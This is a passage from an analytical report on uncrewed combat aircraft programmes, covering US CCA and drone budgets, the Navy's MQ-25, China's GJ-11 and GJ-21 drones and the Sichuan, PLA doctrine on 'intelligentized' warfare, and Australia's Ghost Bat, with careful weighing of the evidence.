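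These figures cover only the aircraft, not software licences, missiles, maintenance, crews, shelters or replacements for losses. Losses matter more for an attritable aircraft than for most. A fleet of 1,000 that lost 5% of its aircraft each year, in accidents or combat, would need 50 replacements a year at a total cost of $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion, more than the whole 2027 procurement request. Later increments may cost more or less than the first.

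Prices give some support to the idea that the Air Force is buying CCAs because crewed fighters are expensive. For $25 billion to $30 billion, it could buy about 310 to 375 F-35As at $80 million each, or about three times as many CCAs. Whether three CCAs are worth more than one F-35 has to be judged from the wargames, not from cost per aircraft.

### Replicator and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

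The Pentagon has also tried to buy cheaper uncrewed systems in bulk, outside the normal programmes of the Air Force and Navy. It launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in combat, and asked for $500 million for it in fiscal 2025. By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 to coordinate purchases of uncrewed systems, has since absorbed Replicator.

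The DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion, about 237 times as much, Task & Purpose reported. Some accounts give $54.6 billion. The extra $1 billion may be a separate request in the regular budget, where House appropriators put $1 billion for the group, but the only evidence for this is that the amounts match.

The multiple is misleading in any case, partly because some of the increase is probably existing work under a new heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the money was for "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, operations, training and maintenance, and that it would bring them under common oversight for the first time. The existing work may include the small attack drones and uncrewed boats that the services have been buying separately. A better baseline may be the $13.4 billion that Pentagon officials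 said their fiscal 2026 request contained for autonomous systems of all kinds. The new request is four times as large, though the definitions may not match. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money, but could do so in two. Over five years it comes to about $10.7 billion a year, which would be no increase on $13.4 billion if all the older spending had moved to the group.

The $53.6 billion seems to exclude the CCA purchase, despite the word "all". The Air Force requested CCA procurement in the regular budget, while the DAWG's funding was in a separate request that required a different kind of law.

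Most US defence money is discretionary, so Congress must approve it each year in an appropriations bill, which usually needs 60 of the 100 Senate votes to advance. The administration sought $350 billion of its defence budget as mandatory spending through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. That $350 billion included the whole $53.6 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The House Appropriations Committee, which the president's party controls, called the approach "risky and uncoordinated".

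Neither chamber has come close to matching the request for the DAWG. In June, House appropriators offered the DAWG $1 billion and the CCA $977 million for procurement, according to Insinna's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's summary gives the same CCA figure, which is 2 per cent below the Air Force's request. In November, Republican appropriators in the Senate proposed an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, within $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The $3 billion is about 6 per cent of the DAWG request and 13 times the group's 2026 budget. The bill was still a draft for the committee's use (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

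On 1 September Congress passed a stopgap that extended fiscal 2026 spending levels to 11 December. Hadley (2026) explained in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that such measures usually bar new programmes from starting. They also leave out reconciliation money, which hurts the CCA more than most programmes. Of the roughly $828 million it received for fiscal 2026, $677 million came from the 2025 reconciliation law and only $151 million from regular appropriations, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase*. The programme can presumably keep spending what remains of the reconciliation money, but the stopgap renews only the regular appropriation.

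On 5 December Representative Joe Courtney said negotiators would probably extend the stopgap into March, with exemptions for urgent programmes. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* also reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had conceded that reconciliation would probably fail, though he was looking at other ways to get the money. Unless the CCA gets an exemption, the first lot could therefore slip to spring 2027, and the Air Force would lose the four months it gained in June.

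Senate appropriators have a more general complaint about one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after the law passed, and argues that companies invest in factories when they expect orders every year. This argument suits the committee, which controls annual spending, but it also applies well to drones. A manufacturer that builds a plant for a two-year surge has to find other customers in the third year. Pentagon officials recognised the problem and planned to taper the DAWG's purchases to keep production lines open.

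### The Navy's uncrewed aircraft

Northrop Grumman built two tailless, uncrewed X-47B demonstrator jets for the Navy long before the CCA programme existed. In May 2013 one took off by catapult from the carrier *George H.W. Bush*, and in July it landed on the ship autonomously. In 2015 an X-47B refuelled in flight from a tanker.

The Navy had planned a follow-on aircraft for surveillance and strike, but officials and members of Congress disagreed about which should be its main role. In early 2016 the Pentagon dropped that plan in favour of an uncrewed tanker, which became the MQ-25 Stingray. Boeing won the contract in 2018.

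There is a good case that this episode shows services protecting their own pilots' missions. An uncrewed strike jet would have competed with crewed fighters for deck space, whereas a tanker makes those fighters more useful. China was already building missiles to keep carriers at a distance, so a planner reacting only to China might have kept the long-range strike aircraft. But there were also respectable reasons to choose the tanker, which was technically easier and would free fighters from refuelling duty.

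Even for the MQ-25, the easier aircraft, the first operational date has slipped by two and a half years, according to GAO. Programme officials blamed problems building the first test aircraft and qualifying parts. A strike at Boeing's St. Louis plant from August to November 2025 added an estimated seven months to the production of test aircraft. A Boeing-owned prototype flew in 2019, but the first MQ-25 from the Navy's programme did not fly until April 2026. The Navy approved the start of production a month later.

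GAO's cost table lists the MQ-25's software at $193.6 million, or 1.17 per cent of the total acquisition cost. This implies a total of about $16.5 billion in 2025 dollars, or nearly $220 million for each of the 76 planned aircraft. That figure includes development and control stations, spread over a small fleet, so it is not comparable with the $30 million quoted for a CCA, which covers only the aircraft. GAO also found that the MQ-25's unit cost had risen by 4 per cent in a year, and that the fixed-price development contract had left the Navy without data on what the aircraft cost to build.

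The auditors worry most that the Navy will be building aircraft while it is still testing them. It plans to acquire three production aircraft before developmental testing ends in early 2028, and to finish its cybersecurity tests in October 2028. If the tests find a fault, the Navy will have to pay to fix aircraft it has already bought. The Air Force is taking a similar risk with the CCA by planning to order the first lot before it has chosen the mission software. A-GRA should reduce the cost of any fixes, because replacing software is cheaper than rebuilding part of the aircraft.

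The Navy is also committed to another crewed fighter. On 29 September 2026 the Pentagon announced a contract worth more than $20 billion for Boeing to build the F/A-XX, which will start to replace the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers in the 2030s. Losey (2026), in *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy’s F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*, reported that the F/A-XX will be able to control Navy CCAs, which are at an earlier stage than the Air Force's. Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, a former head of the Navy's air warfare division, said in 2025 that it could be the Navy's last crewed tactical fighter.

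The F/A-XX award came after a long fight in Washington. The Navy was reportedly close to choosing a winner in March 2025, but the Pentagon held back. The White House opposed extra money for the aircraft because it might delay the Air Force's new fighter, the F-47, according to the Defense Daily headline *Trump Admin Says House Defense Spending Bill’s F/A-XX Increase Risks Delaying*. Boeing also builds the F-47, so the two programmes may compete for its engineers. Lawmakers overruled the White House in the fiscal 2026 spending bill. They barred the Pentagon from using funds to "pause, cancel, or terminate" the F/A-XX and complained that officials had spent most of the previous year's money on contract extensions with little result (Defense One, 2026).

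The Senate Appropriations Committee put the F/A-XX increase at $971.5 million, while the agreement that TWZ quoted gives $897.3 million above the president's request. The $74.2 million difference is about the amount the administration had requested, so the larger figure is probably the total including that request. Congress forced the purchase on a reluctant administration in a dispute over which American fighter should come first. Both sides cited rivalry with China, so that rivalry can't explain why Congress won.

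GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 200 officials, attributes the Navy's slow progress on uncrewed systems mainly to leadership turnover and the budget process, rather than to technology. Senior leaders kept changing, and priorities changed with them, so reforms that the Navy had recognised as necessary for over a decade did not happen. The budget process was organised around individual ships, submarines and aircraft, so an uncrewed vessel had to compete for money against a destroyer or a carrier, and usually lost. Sensors and software that several kinds of drone could share did not clearly belong to any part of that budget.

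The Navy had recognised some of these problems itself, and in 2021 it published a plan to organise spending around capabilities instead of platforms. By March 2025 it had not made the change. GAO gives two examples of the older approach, a large uncrewed ship and a very large uncrewed submarine. The Navy finalised the requirements for both before it had learned much from using them.

GAO's findings may not apply fully to aircraft, because the study dealt mainly with surface and undersea systems. They may also be out of date, since fieldwork ended in March 2025 and the June 2026 text is a declassified version of a report from that month. Later in 2025 the Navy put its purchases of autonomous systems under one executive, which GAO accepts may address its recommendations. Still, the findings fit Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory better than any theory about rivals, because the Navy had the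 money and, by its own account, the need, but its organisation held it back.

### Which rivals the documents mention

Officials seldom name China when they ask for money for these aircraft, though its build-up may drive the purchases. The June contract announcement does not mention China, Ukraine or Iran, but Meink spoke of staying ahead of "the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's usual phrase for China. General Wilsbach told Congress that CCAs and the F-47 would add combat mass and complicate targeting for an adversary he did not name, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders outline readiness, modernization priorities in FY27 budget testimony*.

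| Document or statement | Countries and wars mentioned | Reason for buying |
|---|---|---|
| CCA contract announcement, U.S. Air Force | None by name; "the pacing challenge" | Reach, survivability, numbers |
| Wilsbach's budget testimony, U.S. Air Force | None | Numbers; complicating enemy targeting |
| Pentagon official on the DAWG, Task & Purpose | None | Common oversight of uncrewed systems |
| House defence subcommittee chairman, Insinna | "Recent conflicts" | Urgent need for munitions and technology |
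| Opening of the Senate explanatory statement, Senate Appropriations Committee | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea; US operations in 2026 | Aligned adversaries, low munitions stocks, slow learning from recent wars |
| Audit of Navy autonomous systems, GAO | Ukraine, the Middle East | Drones are disrupting naval warfare |
| Officials on the F/A-XX award, Losey | None | Air superiority in contested airspace |

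Of these seven, only the Senate statement names China, in a list with three other states. The tally is a weak test because seven documents are a small sample, officials often avoid naming China in public for diplomatic reasons, and GAO removed details of the Navy's strategic plans from the version it published. The same officials have spoken more openly about China on other occasions. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in 2023, she presented it as an answer to China's advantage in mass.

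Recent wars come up mostly in discussions of drones in general and of munitions. Benjamin Jensen of the Washington think tank CSIS, commenting on the DAWG request in Task & Purpose, cited Iranian drones costing about $100,000 that had destroyed radars worth millions, and Ukraine's use of drones on land and at sea. The DAWG's request also jumped after those events, as one would expect if lessons from other wars were driving it. By contrast, the CCA programme's development money dates from fiscal 2024, before the Iran war, and neither the Air Force's announcement nor Wilsbach's testimony cites a recent war. Officials justify the programme by the need for large numbers of aircraft in heavily defended airspace, which describes the western Pacific much better than Ukraine.

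The size of the planned fleet is weaker evidence of a reaction to China. The figure of 1,000 came from pairing two CCAs with each advanced American fighter, not from a count of Chinese aircraft. In Richardson's model, that looks more like the constant g than a reaction to the rival's spending. But the fighters may themselves be a response to China, in which case the CCA figure reflects that reaction indirectly. Budget documents can't settle this, because the planning assumptions behind the fighter force are mostly classified. A change in the CCA target soon after a change in China's fleet would be clearer evidence, if officials linked the two. The target of at least 500 by 2032 is faster than the original plan, but the Air Force has publicly said this is because the aircraft are cheaper and the companies readier than it expected.

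## What Chinese announcements, images and military writing show

Nobody outside the Chinese government can check China's purchases in this way. Beijing announces total defence spending each March but no price or quantity for any aircraft, and China has no public auditor like GAO. Outsiders instead combine official announcements with satellite images, hobbyists' photographs and Chinese officers' professional writing. They can usually work out that an aircraft exists and roughly when it first flew, but they rarely learn how many the PLA has or how much of the flying the aircraft's software does.

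### How outsiders piece a programme together

Xinhua, the state news agency, carries short announcements cleared by the armed forces. These are fairly reliable on whether something happened, since foreign satellites might expose a false one. Global Times, a party tabloid, adds praise from commentators it calls military affairs experts, which is much weaker evidence. One of them, Zhang Xuefeng, told the paper that the GJ-21, a naval drone, is stealthier than the stealth fighters now in service and has a combat radius comparable to the much larger J-20's. Indian Defense News' *China Unveils Closer Look At GJ-11 Stealth Combat Drone* (2026) reports that Beijing has published no performance figures for the GJ-11, the land-based aircraft from which the GJ-21 derives.

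Trucks carry the drones in Chinese parades, so spectators can't easily tell a working aircraft from a mock-up. TWZ identified the GJ-11 in the September 2025 parade as a mock-up, although real GJ-11s were flying by then.

The PLA has less control over commercial satellites. The Aviationist (2025) noted that by June 2024 their images had shown GJ-11 mock-ups on Changxing island near Shanghai, about a mile from the yard that was building the drone carrier *Sichuan*. This strongly suggested that the navy wanted a shipborne version, which the manufacturer had already shown in a promotional video. Such images show an aircraft's outline and where it is parked, but not its software.

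Amateur photographs and videos spread on Chinese social media, often without a date or place. The authorities punish some of the people who take them, so those that stay online may be the ones censors tolerate. They are most useful when other evidence supports them. In October 2025, for example, photographs showed the *Sichuan* facing open water with its catapult uncovered and lit at night. A safety notice had closed the water in front of the dock from 20 to 29 October for "underwater activities". The Aviationist (2025) inferred from the photographs and the notice that the yard was testing the catapult, probably by firing weighted sleds off the deck.

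Procurement notices show what PLA units want to buy. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from eight months of 2020. Secret contracts never appear on the public sites, and public notices can be taken down. In November 2025, according to *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2025), the PLA briefly posted notices that barred four universities from tenders in one of its regional commands for rigging bids on two projects, one of them for a data-correlation algorithm.

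The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces draws on secret intelligence. Its counts of ships and aircraft are probably the best available, but outsiders can't check them, and the Pentagon benefits when the threat looks serious. The report's forecasts also change. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stock of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, to at least double within a decade. A year later it expected China to have at least 1,000 by 2030.

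The grades below are rough, and each source does better when another one supports it.

| Evidence | That something exists | That it works as described |
|---|---|---|
| Official announcement | Good | Poor |
| Commentary in state media | Fair | Poor |
| Parade | Fair, because some exhibits are mock-ups | None |
| Commercial satellite image | Good | Fair on where aircraft are based, poor on performance |
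| Amateur photograph or video | Fair | Poor, though it can show an aircraft in flight |
| Procurement notice | Fair, because a tender is an intention | None |
| PLA journal or newspaper article | Poor on particular aircraft | Fair on general weaknesses |
| Pentagon annual report | Good | Fair, on unseen evidence |

### The GJ-11, from display to service

The GJ-11 has a longer public record than most Chinese combat drones. It is a tailless jet built as one broad wing, a shape that reflects little radar energy, and it carries its bombs inside. A less stealthy prototype flew in 2013, according to TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*. The PLA paraded a redesigned mock-up in Beijing in 2019. From 2024, satellites regularly photographed real aircraft at Malan, a secretive test base in the western region of Xinjiang.

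Satellite images showed three GJ-11s at Shigatse, an airfield in Tibet close to the disputed border with India, from 6 August to 5 September 2025. On 11 November, China's air force released an anniversary film in which a GJ-11 leaves its hangar, takes off and flies beside a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, a radar-jamming jet. Some observers took the film as confirmation that the GJ-11 was in service. TWZ thought the film was not enough by itself to confirm this, but saw it as a sign that service was close. A year later, the state broadcaster CCTV said the air force had used the film to reveal the GJ-11's entry into service.

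CCTV's statement is official, but it was made after the fact. The month at Shigatse is better evidence because the air force apparently did not stage it for an audience, though it is equally consistent with a trial deployment or an operational squadron. The aircraft has probably been in service in small numbers since 2025. The PLA has not disclosed how many it has.

CCTV also reported the GJ-11's first live-fire strike in November 2026. Two operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, had converted to drones in five months and hit the target with their first shot, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). Cloud hid the target at first, so Shi flew another circuit before releasing the weapon. TWZ was puzzled that an aircraft with years of test flights had only now made its first strike, according to UA.News' summary of its article, *China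 says GJ-11 drone carried out first strike mission*. Zhang Xuefeng said the hit meant the drone had achieved combat capability, according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability*. A single hit in training shows that the sensor and the weapon release work, but it is little guide to how the aircraft would fare against an enemy's air defences.

CCTV calls the GJ-11 a loyal wingman, a common name for an uncrewed aircraft that flies with crewed fighters, but its footage shows something closer to how the US Air Force flies the Reaper. Operators control the whole flight from a ground cabin, and their training sessions usually last more than six hours. Global Times reported that the air force can load the cabin onto a transport aircraft and send it to the front. The operators may give short instructions that software carries out, or their control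 may be closer to flying by hand. Nobody outside the PLA knows how far a fighter pilot can direct the aircraft. The formation flights don't show this, since a drone can hold position beside a J-20 while someone on the ground directs it.

Chinese pilots are at least preparing to work with such aircraft. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) relays PLA reports that a brigade in southern China has added drone wingmen to the ground simulators its younger pilots use, along with waves of attackers and electronic jamming. It also cites a study from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which found that PLA units had begun testing crewed and uncrewed aircraft together as early as 2024. One of these units, a J-20 brigade at Wuhu in eastern China, rehearsed missions to penetrate enemy defences. Simulators can teach pilots when to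 send a drone ahead, but the simulated drones behave as programmed and may not match real ones.

### The uncrewed fighters in the September 2025 parade

On 3 September 2025 the PLA marked the 80th anniversary of Japan's defeat with a parade that included several uncrewed combat aircraft it had not officially shown before. Working from the same broadcast, Chen counted two large combat drones and two wingmen in *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade*, while TWZ counted at least five new designs in *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade*. The difference may depend on whether the flying-wing type counts as new.

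Michael Dahm, an analyst at the Mitchell Institute, a US airpower think tank, said that China seemed to be working on five CCAs, labelled Type A to Type E, and that Type C was missing from the parade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* described one exhibit as an apparent clone of the American XQ-58 and another as a clone of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia.

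The two larger aircraft are harder to match with Western aircraft. Both are tailless, and Chinese announcers described them as "unmanned air dominance planes", Janes reported. They are about the size of the J-10, a crewed Chinese fighter, according to measurements from satellite images, and much larger than the American CCAs. TWZ noted that the US Air Force is not publicly developing a drone of this kind.

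All four aircraft that Janes examined carried serial numbers like those of a drone unit at Hotan, an airfield in Xinjiang where the PLA tests new types. This suggests a trial unit was already flying them or expected to, though serial numbers can also be painted on mock-ups.

One of the large designs has probably flown. In July 2025, weeks before the parade, a video on Weibo, a Chinese social network, showed a tailless drone with a diamond-shaped wing beside a propeller-driven transport aircraft. Analysts estimated from the transport's size that the drone was about 15 metres long, compared with 9 to 12 for typical wingmen, according to VietTimes' *Máy bay không đuôi bí ẩn Trung Quốc xuất hiện*. Its shape matched that of an aircraft in satellite images taken on 11 June of a base outside Beijing, where the PLA was apparently rehearsing the parade. Nobody has established where or when the video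 was made.

The FH-97A is another wingman. Its maker, a state company, showed a related model in 2021 and a redesigned one in 2022. At the 2026 airshow in Zhuhai, in southern China, the company displayed an apparently full-sized aircraft, and images emerged of it taking off from a runway. The aircraft carried air force markings, but UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* pointed out that these don't prove the air force has bought it.

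| Aircraft | Best public evidence that it flies | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | Official film; satellite images at several bases | Reported in air force service since 2025 |
| GJ-21 | Amateur photographs from November 2025; announced flight from a ship | In trials |
| Two large "air dominance" types | One unverified video that resembles one of them | Displayed |
| Wingmen resembling the XQ-58 and MQ-28 | None beyond the parade and its serial numbers | Displayed |
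| FH-97A | Images of flight tests | Displayed; service unconfirmed |

### The *Sichuan*

The *Sichuan* is China's first Type 076 amphibious assault ship. These ships carry troops and land them by helicopter and landing craft, and most can launch only helicopters and jets that land vertically. But the *Sichuan* has an electromagnetic catapult and arresting gear, equipment usually found only on aircraft carriers.

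A ship's deck is too short for a heavy jet to reach flying speed under its own power, so a catapult pulls it. The *Sichuan*'s catapult is 116 metres long, according to La Razón's *China pone a prueba su porta-drones de 40.000 toneladas*. If a drone needs 250 kilometres an hour to fly, it must accelerate steadily over that length at about twice the acceleration due to gravity, for a little over three seconds. The operators can vary the pull to suit light or heavy aircraft. To land, the aircraft lowers a hook that catches one of three cables stretched across the deck, and the cable drags it to a stop. With this equipment the ship can fly drones that carry more fuel and weapons than an unassisted take-off would allow. Song Zhongping, another Global Times commentator, put the GJ-21's take-off weight at more than ten tonnes.

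The yard started assembling the *Sichuan*'s hull in October 2023 and launched the ship on 27 December 2024. It left for its first sea trial on 14 November 2025, 25 months after the keel was laid, and spent three days testing its engines and electrical systems, without flying any aircraft. USS *America*, the nearest American equivalent and a smaller ship, took 53 months to reach that stage, according to The Maritime Executive's *China's New Catapult-Equipped Amphib Heads Out on Sea Trials* (2025). The yard builds container ships and gas carriers alongside its warships, and the commercial orders help pay for its equipment and workforce.

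Public evidence about the GJ-21 is less complete. The first clear photographs of it in flight, with its hook down, appeared around 1 November 2025. Early in 2026, a drone sat under a tarpaulin on the *Sichuan*'s deck in dry dock, and Janes judged in *China's Type 076 Sichuan takes on GJ-21 UCAV mock-up* that development was unfinished. By 21 April the ship was on its eighth round of trials, according to The Aviationist (2026), and that month it sailed to the South China Sea.

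On 30 October 2026 Xinhua reported that the GJ-21 had "recently" completed its first take-off and landing aboard the *Sichuan*. The report, *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (2026), is one sentence attributed to "a navy source". It doesn't give the date or place of the test, the sea conditions or the number of flights. It also doesn't mention the catapult, although an aircraft of that weight could hardly take off from the ship without one. State television reported the same day that the ship had held several trials in late October at undisclosed locations.

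*China Claims GJ-21 Naval UCAV has Flown from Type 076 Sichuan LHD* (Satam, 2026) notes that neither the armed forces nor state media released a photograph or video of the flight. Instead, the military's social media account posted artwork and CCTV broadcast an animation. Indian Defense News reported in November that there was still no footage. The PLA is sometimes much more open. In September 2025 it released nearly nine minutes of video showing three types of crewed aircraft taking off from and landing on the *Fujian*, its newest carrier (The Aviationist, 2025).

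The PLA may be hiding details of the landing system, or the flight may have looked less smooth than it wanted. The take-off and landing probably did happen. On 6 November Chen Xi, a defence ministry spokesperson, called the event an important milestone, and a named official's statement is a stronger commitment than one from an unnamed navy source. The earlier photographs also showed an aircraft built to land this way. But one take-off and one landing do not show that the ship can launch and recover drones all day in rough weather, and nothing published shows the GJ-21 finding a target or releasing a weapon while operating from the ship.

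State media also called the flight "a global first", which is true only with several qualifications. The X-47B had already done the same from a US carrier in 2013. Turkey's TB3, a propeller drone, took off from and landed on the assault ship *Anadolu* in November 2024 without a catapult or arresting cables. Zhang Xuefeng called the Chinese flight the first catapult launch of a large stealth strike drone from an amphibious assault ship, which is probably correct. Song Zhongping went further and told Global Times that the *Sichuan* now had the basic combat capability of a drone carrier. He also said that technical constraints had ended the X-47B programme, but did not mention the argument in Washington over its successor's role.

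Song's comparison has some merit, because the US Navy followed the X-47B with a tanker, while China has built a ship around an armed drone and may put that drone into service. Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone’s takeoff* reports that commentators on CCTV thought it highly likely that the GJ-21 lands with automated help from the ship. That would be flight autonomy, and an impressive example if it works in bad weather. The PLA has published nothing about the GJ-21's mission autonomy, which is a separate matter.

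In a war in the Taiwan Strait, the *Sichuan* would add fairly little to what China can already do from airfields on land. It would matter more east of Taiwan, where it could search for approaching US ships, or in the South China Sea. Submarines and missiles would threaten it in either place, and Morris and colleagues argue that the navy needs stronger escorts and air defences before it sends the ship into dangerous waters.

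### "Intelligentized" warfare and its doubters

PLA theorists describe modern war as passing through three stages. Mechanised war relied on engines and armour, and "informatized" war on networks and precision weapons. In "intelligentized" war, AI helps to find targets, advise commanders and run large numbers of uncrewed weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described this last stage as "on the horizon", and in 2020 the Communist Party told the PLA to pursue all three together. Before the US Air Force's CCA programme existed, the PLA therefore already had a doctrinal reason to want uncrewed aircraft.

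In June 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, urged commanders to use drones in large numbers and to build new doctrine around them instead of treating them as support, VietTimes reported. Such articles promote an official position, so they are poor evidence of what units can do.

Chinese officers' complaints about their own forces are more informative because such problems are awkward to admit. In November 2025 Zhang Youxia, then a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, published an essay in the party newspaper *People's Daily*. He listed unmanned systems and information networks among the areas where problems were holding back the PLA, and criticised wasteful procurement and work detached from actual combat. Morris and colleagues read the essay as a frank account of failures in how the PLA governs itself. Several senior officers, including the head of the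 equipment development department, had missed the *Fujian*'s commissioning that month and were presumably under investigation. The essay calls for some caution, since PLA leaders often publish such criticism to push a reform through.

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another CSET study, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The writers expected AI to matter greatly but worried about poor military data, weak networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. American officers raise much the same concerns. The articles reflect the views of defence scholars, which may differ from those of the people who buy weapons.

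The PLA has also long doubted its own people, as Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, described in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). PLA publications complain of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. If leaders believe this, they have a reason to want machines that advise commanders or decide for them, though the party's emphasis on political control is a reason to keep those machines under tight control.

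The GJ-11's ground cabin may be a compromise between the two, or it may only reflect an early stage of development. Close control also leaves the drone more exposed to jamming, and Morris and colleagues identify data links and satellites as a weak point of the Chinese system.

### Reacting, leading or following a plan

Beijing doesn't publish the dates of its decisions, so only the visible events can be compared.

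| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Forerunner of the GJ-11 flies | X-47B flies from a carrier |
| 2016 | | Pentagon drops the planned carrier strike drone for a tanker |
| 2019 | Redesigned GJ-11 mock-up on parade | XQ-58 flies |
| 2021 | FH-97 model on display | |
| 2023 | Work on the *Sichuan*'s hull begins | Air Force describes a notional fleet of 1,000 CCAs |
| 2024 | J-20 units test teaming; *Sichuan* launched | Air Force picks CCA prototype makers |
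| 2025 | New types on parade; GJ-11 reported in service | CCA prototypes fly |
| 2026 | GJ-21 reported aboard the *Sichuan* | CCA production contracts; first MQ-25 of the Navy's programme flies |

The GJ-11 can't be a reply to the CCA programme, because it is about a decade older. Its forerunner may owe something to the X-47B, which China's designers must have known about. But after the Pentagon gave up its own carrier-based strike drone in 2016, China redesigned the GJ-11 and built a ship that could launch a version of it. China therefore seems to have been following its own plan rather than simply matching American moves, though the plan may still be aimed at American forces. A stealthy drone that attacks air defences and ships would be useful in a war against the US Navy whether or not the Navy had one too.

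China looks more like a follower in the smaller wingmen. The FH-97 appeared two years after the XQ-58 flew, and two of the parade types closely resemble the XQ-58 and the MQ-28. Similar shapes are weak evidence, since engineers who want a cheap, stealthy jet tend to arrive at similar designs, but here the dates also support this view. PLA researchers do study American work. A November 2025 journal article from a PLA unit and a state electronics institute analysed the US Navy's AI projects for tracking activity at sea and recommended how China's navy might use the technology.

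China may be ahead in large uncrewed fighters, or it may have chosen a different approach. The US Air Force has no publicly known equivalent, but it could have a secret one, or it may have concluded that a drone the size of a crewed fighter would cost too much to risk. The size of the Chinese aircraft shows ambition, but there is no evidence yet that they can fight.

Three GJ-11s spent a month in Tibet, which borders India, so the United States is not the only rival the PLA has in mind. Chen Xi's explanation in Global Times' *Successful takeoff & landing of China's GJ-21 shipborne stealth drone marks milestone* (2026) is broad enough to fit almost any purpose. He said China was modernising according to "operational requirements" while "keeping pace with global military technological advances", purely to protect its sovereignty, security and development.

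## Allied agreements and purchases

Allied governments publish far more about their programmes than Beijing does, but much of it describes what they hope to do. Ministers can easily announce a ten-year spending plan or an agreement to cooperate. A contract is stronger evidence because it commits money, and a delivered aircraft is stronger still. News reports sometimes confuse these stages. In December 2025, Reuters' *Australia orders operational Ghost Bat drone for military after weapons test* (2025) described a A$1.4 billion contract for six drones, but the contract was worth A$754 million and covered seven.

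### Australia's Ghost Bat

Boeing's Australian subsidiary developed the MQ-28A Ghost Bat drone with the Royal Australian Air Force, and the partners first showed a model in 2019 under the name Loyal Wingman. Reuters called it the first military aircraft designed in Australia in more than 50 years. It first flew in February 2021 over the Woomera range in South Australia, according to Army Recognition's *Australia approves Japanese participation in MQ-28A Ghost Bat drone testing*. That was more than three years before the US Air Force picked companies to build its CCA prototypes.

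The aircraft is 11.7 metres long and has a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (about 3,700 kilometres). Ground crews can swap its nose section to change the sensors. Its crewed partners are the F-35A and Super Hornet fighters and the E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar and a crew that directs other aircraft.

Boeing has planned three versions, or blocks, of the Ghost Bat. Eight Block 1 aircraft are used for testing, although Janes reported in 2024 that the contract was for ten. In February 2024 the government ordered three of the improved Block 2. According to Janes, Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, said then that most of the money would go into the technology that lets the aircraft work with each other and with crewed aircraft. In December 2025, a day after a Ghost Bat first shot down a target drone, the government ordered six more Block 2s and the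 first Block 3. Breaking Defense's *Aussies buy seven more MQ-28 Ghost Bat CCAs following live-fire demo* (2025) reported that the design changes in Block 3 include an internal weapons bay. The bay can hold one missile the size of an AIM-120 or two small bombs.

According to Arthur (2026), Australia is on course to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. These are presumably the three Block 2s from 2024 and the seven new aircraft. One of the seven is a Block 3, which the government describes as a prototype, so nine may be a safer estimate. Boeing (2025) said only that its deliveries would support the development of an operational capability by 2028.

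Conroy has talked of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. Australia flies 72 F-35As and 24 Super Hornets, so that ratio would mean nearly 300 uncrewed aircraft, though he may have been counting other kinds of drone. Boeing's new factory at Toowoomba in Queensland, which should open in 2027, makes sense only if orders grow well beyond ten aircraft.

### The wrong unit price

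A$1.4 billion divided by six aircraft is A$233 million each, or about US$155 million. This is almost twice the price of an F-35A, although the drone is meant to be cheap.

In the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), ministers said they would invest about A$1.4 billion to turn the Ghost Bat into an operational system, including contracts for six Block 2 aircraft and a Block 3 prototype. They did not claim that the full sum was for the six aircraft alone. EX2's *Ghost Bat to go into production* explained that Boeing's A$754 million contract was part of the A$1.4 billion.

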